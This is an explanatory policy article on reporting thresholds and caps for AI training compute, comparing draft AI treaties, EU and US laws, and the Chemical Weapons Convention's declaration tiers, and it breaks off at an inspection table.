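# Declaration Bands Below Prohibited Limits on AI Training Compute

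## What a declaration band is and why runs near a cap cause disputes

A declaration band is a range below a legal limit in which an activity is lawful but whoever carries it out must report it. Arms control treaties and merger laws contain versions of it, and several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would apply it to the computation used to train AI models. These proposals would set a cap on training compute, above which nobody may train a model, and a lower reporting threshold, where the duty to declare begins. The declaration band is the range between the two. No treaty with a compute cap appears to be in force, so anyone designing a band has to rely on draft texts and the record of older regimes.

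Suppose a treaty caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and training compute is the total FLOP that the rules count towards a training run. A developer in one member state releases a model and says the run used 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A foreign government estimates 1.1 × 10^24 from satellite images, chip sales and the dates of the run. The run was lawful and 20% below the cap if the developer is right, but if the government is right, the developer's state has let someone break the treaty.

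Runs of this size are not unusual. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute.

The disagreement does not require bad faith either. The two figures differ by a factor of just under 1.4. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates made by the two standard methods and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with wide scatter. This ordinary difference leads to an accusation because the run is near the cap. If the developer had estimated 0.1 × 10^24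 and the government 0.14 × 10^24, both would have placed the run far below the limit. When estimates commonly differ by a factor of 1.4, a foreign government may estimate that any run its developer puts above roughly 0.7 × 10^24 exceeds the cap. If they differ by a factor of two, the most that Erben and colleagues expect, this can happen to any run the developer puts above 0.5 × 10^24.

### What a training run is and how to estimate its size

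A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a program feeds the model examples (usually text cut into short pieces called tokens), measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

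Developers normally train a model in two stages. Pre-training starts from a blank model and uses very large general datasets. Post-training continues with the same model on narrower material, which may be worked examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or tasks where a scoring program rewards the model's attempts (reinforcement learning). Post-training used to take an almost negligible share of total compute. Erben and colleagues put the fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 1% of the compute used to pre-train it. They put post-training at about 20% of the total compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason through problems at length.

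One way to estimate training compute starts from the model itself. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections on the way back takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on its AI Act, gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training compute is approximately six times the product of these two numbers, which is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly a thirteenth of the cap in the opening case. The formula is crude but works well when the inputs are known. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B and found a difference of about 6%. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the formula should count only the parameters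 each token uses.

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips actually reach, which is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data. In the Commission's example, a model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on NVIDIA's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training used a little over 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

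A developer can use either method. A foreign government usually cannot, because parameter and token counts are in the developer's files, while buildings, power lines and chip shipments leave traces outside. *Estimation*, a methods page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, shows how outsiders proceed when no figure is public. They identify the chip, guess the number format if they must, look up the peak speed and allow for utilisation. Suppose both sides in the opening case agree that the developer ran 2,000 H100s for 16 days. At 29% utilisation the run used 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 40% it used 1.1 × 10^24. Both rates are well within the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues report for language models, and satellite images cannot show which is correct. The number format affects the estimate even more, since a chip typically runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with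 16-bit numbers.

### What a treaty can require of a run

The word "threshold" covers several legal consequences that are easy to confuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with all of the usual ones, which makes it convenient for comparing them.

| Measure | What it means | In the draft by Scher and colleagues |
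|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Someone gives the authority set facts about a run; the run does not wait for an answer | The state reports a run before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP |
| Prior approval | The run may not start until the authority consents | Inspectors for the United States and China must approve in writing, and either may refuse |
| Monitoring | The authority follows the run while it proceeds | A technical body may ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause |
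| Inspection | Officials visit a site to check a declaration or to look for something undeclared | Inspectors have access to declared chip facilities, and states may also carry out challenge inspections |
| Prohibition | Nobody may carry out the run at all | The ban applies above the cap |

This draft requires approval and monitoring as well as declaration for runs between its reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and its cap of 10^24, so its band works more like a licensing scheme. A treaty doesn't have to combine these requirements. A registry and some clerks are enough to receive declarations, while approval also requires people who can judge each run beforehand and developers who will wait for their decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting as separate interventions, and argues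 that the policy goal should guide where each threshold falls. By the same reasoning, a treaty could set its inspection threshold well above its reporting threshold, so that most declared runs would not be inspected.

A reporting threshold can also exist with no ban above it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and take on further duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but the Act sets no upper limit on compute. A disagreement about whether a model used 0.9 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore about which duties apply, which can cost a company money but does not put a state in breach of a treaty.

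Conversely, an agreement can ban training above a cap without requiring declarations below it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several proposed agreements, including one by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) that prohibits training above 10^25 FLOP and has no lower tier. A developer that stops at 80% of such a cap has no compute-based duty to report the run. The first official document about the run may well be another government's complaint, and by then the developer has good reason to be careful about what it hands over.

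### Three kinds of dispute

The dispute over 0.8 and 1.1 could be about how much compute the run used, which operations count, or whether the declared run was all of the training. It matters which of these the parties disagree about, because evidence that settles one can be useless for another.

In a dispute about how much compute a run used, both sides accept the same counting rules and agree that there was one run, but they differ on facts such as utilisation, chip numbers, hours or tokens. Logs can narrow the difference considerably but will not remove it. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods are approximate, because compilers, drivers and chip instructions affect the true number of operations. The Commission's guidelines allow an estimate that is accurate to within 30%, so a reported 0.8 × 10^24 is compatible with a true figure of 1.04 × 10^24. That tolerance does little harm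 in a law whose thresholds trigger paperwork, but under a cap, a developer could honestly declare a figure below the limit when the true figure was above it. A declaration band is supposed to help by putting the inputs on record before anyone has an accusation to defend. The open questions are whether that early record brings the two sides' estimates closer together and whether foreign governments learn to estimate better from a series of declared runs.

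Even with perfect measurement, people can disagree about which operations count, so both parties in the opening case could be right about what happened in the data centre. Developers who are short of chip memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports that its pre-training runs used about 8.32 operations per parameter per token, where the standard formula gives 6, mainly for this reason. At that ratio, a run that the formula puts at 0.8 × 10^24 operations would use about 1.1 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out these repeated calculations. A government that estimates compute from the number of chips and the hours they ran includes them, along with everything else the machines did, so its figure will tend to be higher than the developer's.

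The total also depends on which stages of training are counted. The technical report for the small language model *Limite 1B* (2026) gives a compute estimate that includes pre-training and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and notes that its estimates for other models count different stages. If the developer's 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP covered only pre-training, and post-training made up a fifth of the total, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be 10^24 FLOP, exactly the cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such a cap, concedes that FLOP accounting still contains technical ambiguities.

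A treaty text can settle some of this in advance, but training methods change faster than treaties do. A band might give the parties practice in applying the counting rules. They would have to apply them to many runs of 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP, where little is at stake, and could agree then on how to treat the awkward cases. The older regimes may help show whether parties would use this opportunity or leave the ambiguities unresolved until they mattered for a run near the cap.

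In the remaining kind of dispute, the developer's figure may be accurate for the run it describes but still mislead. For example, the foreign government's figure of 1.1 × 10^24 might consist of the declared 0.8 × 10^24 and another 0.3 × 10^24 that the developer calls a separate project. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a developer could present consecutive parts of one large run as unrelated runs. It also describes a simpler deception, in which a developer claims that 80% of a data centre is serving users while the entire facility is training a model. Such a dispute can also arise when the developer is honest, because the number of runs behind a single model depends on the text in force. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines post-training as a training run in its own right, whereas the AI Act adds the stages together.

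Checking a declaration does not answer such questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes confirming that declared work is accurate from confirming that no undeclared large-scale work took place, whether on known or hidden chip clusters. The second task is hard at this scale. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities only down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. The worked example uses a fifth as many chips, 2,000, which at 40% utilisation reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

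Without a band, a government that suspects hidden work on a run has to show that that work took the run past the cap. If the reporting threshold is a hundredth of the cap, the government need only show that undeclared work exceeded that smaller amount. This is the most ambitious claim for a declaration band, but a developer willing to split a run into pieces below the cap may be just as willing to split it into pieces below the reporting threshold.

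## Reporting thresholds and caps in AI law and draft treaties

Existing AI laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers must report or publish information. None of them bans a training run for being too large. Only drafts by researchers and campaigners would do so, and most of these also have a lower tier below the limit. These lower tiers are the closest models for a declaration band, but all of them require developers to get permission to train.

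### Laws with a threshold and no cap

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The notice may therefore arrive before the run has finished, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the Act contains no formula for adjusting it (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically, but 10^25 was still in force in September 2026, according to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026).

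The EU also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission's guidelines treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have duties such as keeping technical documentation, but they do not have to notify the Commission about a model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, but it allows only 72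 hours to report an incident. Both laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, so a foreign government could not rely on them to learn that a particular training run had started.

The United States had a federal rule that was closer to a declaration. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training above 10^26 operations and also covered computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari says the order showed that a government can administer compute-based reporting, but that nobody tested the reports against a developer with a reason to mislead. The same survey found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. These laws are reasonable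 evidence that developers can produce a figure when a regulator asks for one, but they provide very little evidence about whether a rival government would believe it.

### The tiers in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, sets a training cap of 10^24 FLOP and a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It also requires states to prohibit any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Developers may train below 10^22 FLOP without notifying the treaty's technical body.

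MIRI intended the separate post-training limit for models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many with parameters that anyone could download. A treaty cannot recall those models, but it can forbid large modifications to them. Article IV goes beyond this purpose by banning any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, including one on a model lawfully pre-trained under the treaty. Suppose the developer in the opening case spent 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, and post-training made up a fifth of the total. The pre-training run would be lawful, but the post-training run would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the post-training limit. Negotiators who borrow this article should decide whether they want that result.

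The American and Chinese inspectors who approve runs inside the band also check that the developer uses only training methods on an approved list, because a better method can produce a more capable model from the same compute. Under the draft, a state that discovers a run on its territory that did not go through this procedure must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the technical body agrees. This lets a government correct a failure before another government accuses it.

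The draft leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, but it still regulates the hardware they use. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calculates that 16 H100s running at peak speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to reach 10^24. At 40% utilisation, the times are about 18 days and five years. The chip rule therefore helps enforce the 10^24 FLOP cap, since a developer using one small unmonitored cluster would need years to exceed it. It does much less to enforce the reporting threshold, which the same cluster could reach within weeks. MIRI also concedes that monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s is probably not reliable.

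The technical body may authorise exceptions to the cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for runs below that level. A government that correctly estimates a run at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP has not yet shown a breach, because an exception might cover the run. The draft has the technical body share information about declared runs with the United States and China, so they would know about such an exception, but other members might not.

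The technical body can propose changes to any of these numbers, and the Director-General can change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could let an emergency reduction expire. A variant of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and gives the decision to a 15-member council. If the members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority decides, so no single power can block the change.

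Revising thresholds quickly makes it easier to respond to a technical advance but creates a problem for training runs in progress. If the Director-General halved the cap to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a developer partway through an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP would be on course to exceed it. A treaty with adjustable thresholds should specify whether the cap in force when a run starts continues to apply to that run. Otherwise, the two sides could rely on different caps.

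### How the other drafts compare

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the MIRI draft with three other proposals that contain compute figures. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan from the campaign organisation ControlAI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for preventing superintelligence while continuing to build more limited AI tools. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. The table gives the figures as Koopmanschap and Barten list them.

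| Proposal | Ban above | Lower tier starts at | What the lower tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s | Licence |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | Not applicable |

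The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues needs a correction, because their paper is safer to cite as a design for enforcement than as a draft with a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The paper mentions that figure as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and describes the consequence of crossing it as "higher scrutiny", which is weaker than a ban. It mainly covers how hardware, chip registries and export controls could enforce a limit, and it leaves the number to a governing body.

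The lower tier of *A Narrow Path* matches another ControlAI proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. This brief for national governments proposes a training licence above 10^25 FLOP and a separate licence for data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s. Applicants for the training licence would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. The brief does not include the 10^27 cap. Its prohibitions apply to capabilities, such as improving other AI systems or escaping a designated environment.

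The gap ratio is 100 in each proposal with a lower tier, and the limits on computing speed in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal are also 100 times apart. Despite sharing this ratio, the proposals differ widely on which runs are dangerous. The MIRI draft would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, unless a carve-out applied. Under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's proposal, the same run would have been below the compute threshold for a training licence.

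These texts also lack a band in which a developer can declare a run and proceed without approval. Requiring permission gives the authority more control than requiring notice, but once inspectors have approved a run, the developer can cite that approval in answer to an accusation, and the inspectors have their own judgement to defend. Anyone who wants a notification-only band has to assemble it from older regimes.

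The closest thing in MIRI's work to a declaration band below a cap is a stage of reporting before any cap exists. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, published in May 2026, describes how the United States and China might reach such an agreement in stages. At an early stage, they would notify each other of major training runs and periodically disclose information about their most consequential AI systems. They would negotiate limits on training only later. An advantage of this order is that both governments would see some declarations before any declared figure could put a state in breach.

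Earlier proposals varied even more. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Some proposals would replace the declaration band with a monopoly. For example, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for everyone. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a single threshold with audits above it. National AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development.

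There is little sign of newer texts. MIRI's summary repeats the three figures from November 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 comparison includes no draft written after 2025. No government appears to have formally proposed a treaty with a compute cap.

### How MIRI chose its numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges how uncertain its figures are. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, so the institute prefers to set the cap too low rather than too high. It chose 10^24 FLOP because models near the frontier in 2025 were trained with somewhat more compute than that, and it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It describes the choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts.

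In setting the reporting threshold at 10^22 FLOP, the institute is also betting that even secret advances in training methods would not make smaller runs dangerous, since nobody would check which methods developers use in them. It gives two further reasons for this figure: models of that size had so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. The technical body would also learn from runs inside the band how fast training methods were improving.

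These reasons for supervising medium-sized runs do not include the possibility that two governments might estimate the same run differently, so MIRI's 10^22 threshold is not evidence of how wide a band must be to prevent disputes over measurement. MIRI also considers whether outsiders could notice a run. It accepts that this favours higher thresholds, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to spot than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but it gives the point little weight.

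Fixed compute thresholds and caps also loosen quickly as training becomes more efficient. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one or two years after publication, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. By that estimate, MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, set below the 2025 frontier, allows about the same capability in late 2026 as 3 × 10^24 FLOP did a year earlier. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

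### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

The main argument for compute thresholds is that developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, but can measure its capabilities only after training. A direct ban on dangerous capabilities would be better targeted, but it would depend on those later measurements. Compute also leaves physical traces, and the United Nations' science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising areas for verification. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that capability tests cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought to test for. They would use the tests to recalibrate the threshold, lowering it when a new model matches an older one with less compute.

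The need to recalibrate also underlies a common objection. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a digest on AI regulation, warns that more efficient designs may make legal definitions based on FLOP unsustainable. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 100 in a little over four years. With a gap ratio of 100, a developer could then match the capability of a run at today's cap while staying below today's reporting threshold, and would not have to declare anything. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

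Supporters of thresholds answer that regulators can revise them. The review by Scholefield and colleagues cites one proposal for annual meetings and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. MIRI would also restrict research into better algorithms, so that the thresholds need to change less. Revision answers the objection in principle, but every reduction brings in more developers and smaller facilities, which are harder to find, and states must keep agreeing to tighter limits on themselves. Restricting research may slow the problem down, but policing research as well as chips is a much larger task than running a declaration system.

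Another objection is that training is only one source of capability. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, make many attempts or use software tools. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more compute to run the model. None of the laws in that survey imposes a duty based on compute used in this way. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for initial screening but are not sufficient on their own.

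That reply works better for a reporting threshold than for a cap. A regulator who uses 10^25 FLOP to decide which models to examine can add other tests for models the threshold misses. A cap is supposed to prevent dangerous models from existing, so it fails if developers can get around it by running smaller models for longer. The speed limits in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal partly address this, because they restrict the machines that run models as well as those that train them. Scher and colleagues accept that their framework focuses on training, and that a model that could cause a catastrophe when used would also need controls on its use.

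Some critics would rather regulate companies than models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that duties should depend mainly on characteristics of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research or compute. SB 53 does some of this by adding a revenue test. In a treaty, a company-based trigger could replace the reporting threshold. A large developer would then have to report all its runs, so it would gain nothing by keeping one just below 10^22 FLOP. The trigger could not replace the cap, because a ban on oversized runs must still define what size is prohibited. It would also miss a new company or a secret government project that did not meet the spending test.

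Any compute threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since nothing happens to a model when its training passes 10^24 FLOP. LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts this in its comments on a draft of the California report on frontier AI, but points out that governments draw numerical lines through continuous quantities in other fields too. Scher and colleagues consider numerical limits particularly useful in treaties because they avoid disputes over how to interpret a phrase such as "dangerous AI". They cite the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That limit spared the two governments an argument about what counted as a large test, though they still had to measure each other's explosions.

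## Deciding what each threshold triggers: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a notification system since 1997. For most of the chemicals on the Convention's lists, a government must declare any factory that uses more than a certain quantity, and inspectors may visit above a second, higher threshold. The factory does not need permission from an international body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects declarations from its 193 member states and publishes figures on how well the system works.

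### The tiers

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, blister agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains some toxic chemicals and many precursors (ingredients) that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a chemical weapon in the First World War and now a raw material for plastics. Further rules cover plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

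The table gives the annual quantities for everything except Schedule 1, as they stand in the Verification Annex to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| Category | State must declare above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, Part A, marked with an asterisk (the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, Part A, other chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
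| Schedule 2, Part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| All unlisted organic chemicals made at a site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The last row has a single threshold, so inspectors may visit any site that a state declares under it. The other rows leave a range in which a site must be declared but does not face routine inspection.

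For Schedule 2, a state counts what a plant produces, processes or consumes, but for Schedule 3 it counts only production. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines a plant as a relatively self-contained area or building, and a plant site as one or more plants under one operational control. The Schedule 3 declaration threshold applies to each plant, while the inspection threshold applies to the site's total from plants that each make more than 30 tonnes. On that wording, a site with ten plants that each made 29 tonnes of phosgene a year could produce 290 tonnes without having to declare any of it.

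### One plant through a year

Suppose a British factory plans to start making ink with thiodiglycol, a Part B chemical, and expects to consume 6 tonnes of it in 2026. That is above the 1-tonne threshold for Part B chemicals, so the government must include the site in its forecast for the year, which was due by 1 November 2025. The UK filed its forecast on 23 September, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The forecast gives the site's name, owner and location, how much thiodiglycol the plant can handle, and how much it expects to use, when and for what purpose.

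In May 2026 the factory wins a large order and needs another 5 tonnes. The government must declare the extra activity at least five days before it begins. By 31 March 2027, 90 days after the end of the year, it must also declare the 11 tonnes the factory actually consumed.

That figure is above the 10-tonne inspection threshold. The rule covers consumption in the previous three calendar years, so the site stays open to inspection until the end of 2029 even if it never buys thiodiglycol again. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They check that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, compare its records with the declared amounts, and look for signs that someone has diverted thiodiglycol to another use. If consumption had stayed at 6 tonnes, the site would have filed the same forms but would not have faced a routine inspection.

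A site that made 250 tonnes of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, would be subject to lighter inspection rules. Software picks Schedule 3 sites partly at random, inspectors give 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than a day unless both sides agree to extend it.

### The limit of the analogy, and Schedule 1

The ink factory could lawfully use 10,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, because the Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose and allows toxic chemicals and precursors in types and quantities that fit a peaceful use. If the factory reported 9 tonnes and a foreign government estimated 11, they would be disagreeing about whether inspectors could make a routine visit, not about whether Britain had broken the treaty. The Schedule 2 and 3 tiers are therefore good evidence about how to run a declaration system, but poor evidence about disputes just below a prohibited quantity.

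Schedule 1 is the closest match because it sets a prohibited quantity. A state may use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (such as testing gas masks). It may not hold more than 1 tonne of them in total at any time or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year.

Below that ceiling, the duties depend on how much each facility makes:

- A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes has no duty to declare under the Convention.
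- A facility that makes between 100 g and 10 kg a year for those purposes needs its own government's approval, and the government must declare it.
- One further facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, with the same approval and declaration.
- Any larger production must take place at a single small-scale facility in each state, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres.

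The government must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it starts work, and must agree inspection procedures with the OPCW before work begins. All declared Schedule 1 facilities are subject to inspection and to monitoring with on-site instruments. At the single small-scale facility, inspectors must specifically verify that the total does not exceed 1 tonne.

Because the 1-tonne ceiling applies to the whole state and the 100 g exemption applies to each laboratory, a government needs to add up small quantities that it never reports to the OPCW. The UK does this through licensing, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero gives staying below 1 tonne as one of the scheme's aims. In 2025, 11 organisations received licences to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, and two of those licences allowed production. A treaty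 that capped a state's total training compute would need similar national records of runs below the reporting threshold. The AI drafts avoid this task by capping each run separately, but they do not limit how many runs of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP a state may allow.

Schedule 1 appears to work smoothly. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 11 of the 28 declared facilities and recorded no uncertainties. However, few governments have a lawful reason to want close to a tonne of nerve agent, so they rarely approach the ceiling. AI developers, by contrast, would have strong commercial reasons to train up to a compute cap. Schedule 1 shows that states will accept declaration and close monitoring below a fixed ceiling, but it offers little experience of measuring quantities near the limit.

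### How complete the declarations are

Many states file late. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), 88 states had declared activities for 2023 by the end of 2024, and 68 of them (77%) had met the deadline. Half of the other 20 were more than 30 days late. The number of late states was usually above 30 until about 2012 and has stayed below 30 since.

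Progress seems to have stalled. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 69 of 90 states submitted their 2024 declarations on time, again 77%. Kuwait's 2024 declaration arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. For 2025, 66 states with something to declare met the deadline.

States file forecasts on time more often than they file reports on past activities. For 2025, 37 of the 39 states with Schedule 2 or 3 sites to forecast met the deadline. This does not show that reporting in advance is easier, because the two groups of states differ. Those that file forecasts have sizeable chemical industries and experienced officials, whereas many of those that report on past activities have only some imports to declare.

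Missing declarations are harder to interpret than late ones. Eight states that had declared activities for 2022 filed nothing for 2023, and the OPCW had to write to ask whether they still had anything to declare. The Convention does not require states with no declarable activity to say so, though some do. A missing declaration can therefore mean either that a state has nothing to declare or that its officials have not prepared the declaration. A compute treaty could avoid this ambiguity with little extra work by requiring every member to file a return, even if it had no runs above the reporting threshold.

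Declarations that arrive on time may still disagree. When one member state exports a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both report the transfer, so the OPCW can compare their figures. In the declarations for 2023, the OPCW (2025) found 807 such transfers above the declaration threshold, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies. Eighty-nine states were involved. Some mismatches have innocent explanations. For example, the two countries can count a shipment in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January.

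The record for Schedule 1 transfers is much better. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before nearly all of them. Of the 29 transfers that states declared for 2023, both sides had notified and declared 28. Schedule 1 transfers are far fewer, but governments also report each planned shipment in advance, which leaves less room for error than adding up a year's trade afterwards. An AI treaty could similarly ask both a cloud provider and its customer to report the same training run. If they report annual totals under their own accounting rules, most pairs of figures may disagree, and inspectors will struggle to pick out the suspicious ones. Two reports on one named run, filed before it starts, would be easier to compare.

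### The argument over mixtures

Industrial chemicals often come in mixtures. Under the Verification Annex, states generally need not declare mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, unless the chemical is easy to recover and its total weight poses a risk. The Annex gives no percentage for a low concentration and leaves the guidelines to the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members.

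The Conference agreed in 2000 that states need not declare mixtures containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 or Schedule 2 Part B chemical. It did not agree on a rule for the more dangerous Schedule 2 Part A chemicals until 2009. Under that rule, mixtures containing up to 1% are exempt, and so are those containing between 1% and 10% if the year's total of the chemical is below the inspection threshold. For example, if a plant produces 10 tonnes of waste in a year containing 5% of a Part A chemical without an asterisk, the waste contains 500 kg of the chemical. That is above the declaration threshold of 100 kg but below the inspection threshold of 1 tonne, so the state need not declare it. If the plant produces 50 tonnes of the same waste, the total is 2.5 tonnes and the state must declare it.

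For the twelve years before that decision, governments applied their own limits to Part A chemicals. Identical plants in different countries could have different duties, and both governments could say they were following the Convention. Limits on training compute raise similar questions, such as whether to count repeated calculations or reinforcement learning. Training methods also keep changing, whereas a 5% chemical mixture was the same in 2009 as in 1997. It would be safer to write a default counting rule into the treaty, to apply until the members agree on a better one, than to leave the rule to a later conference.

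### Inspections

The OPCW gives these figures for the end of 2024.

| Category | Declarable sites | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |

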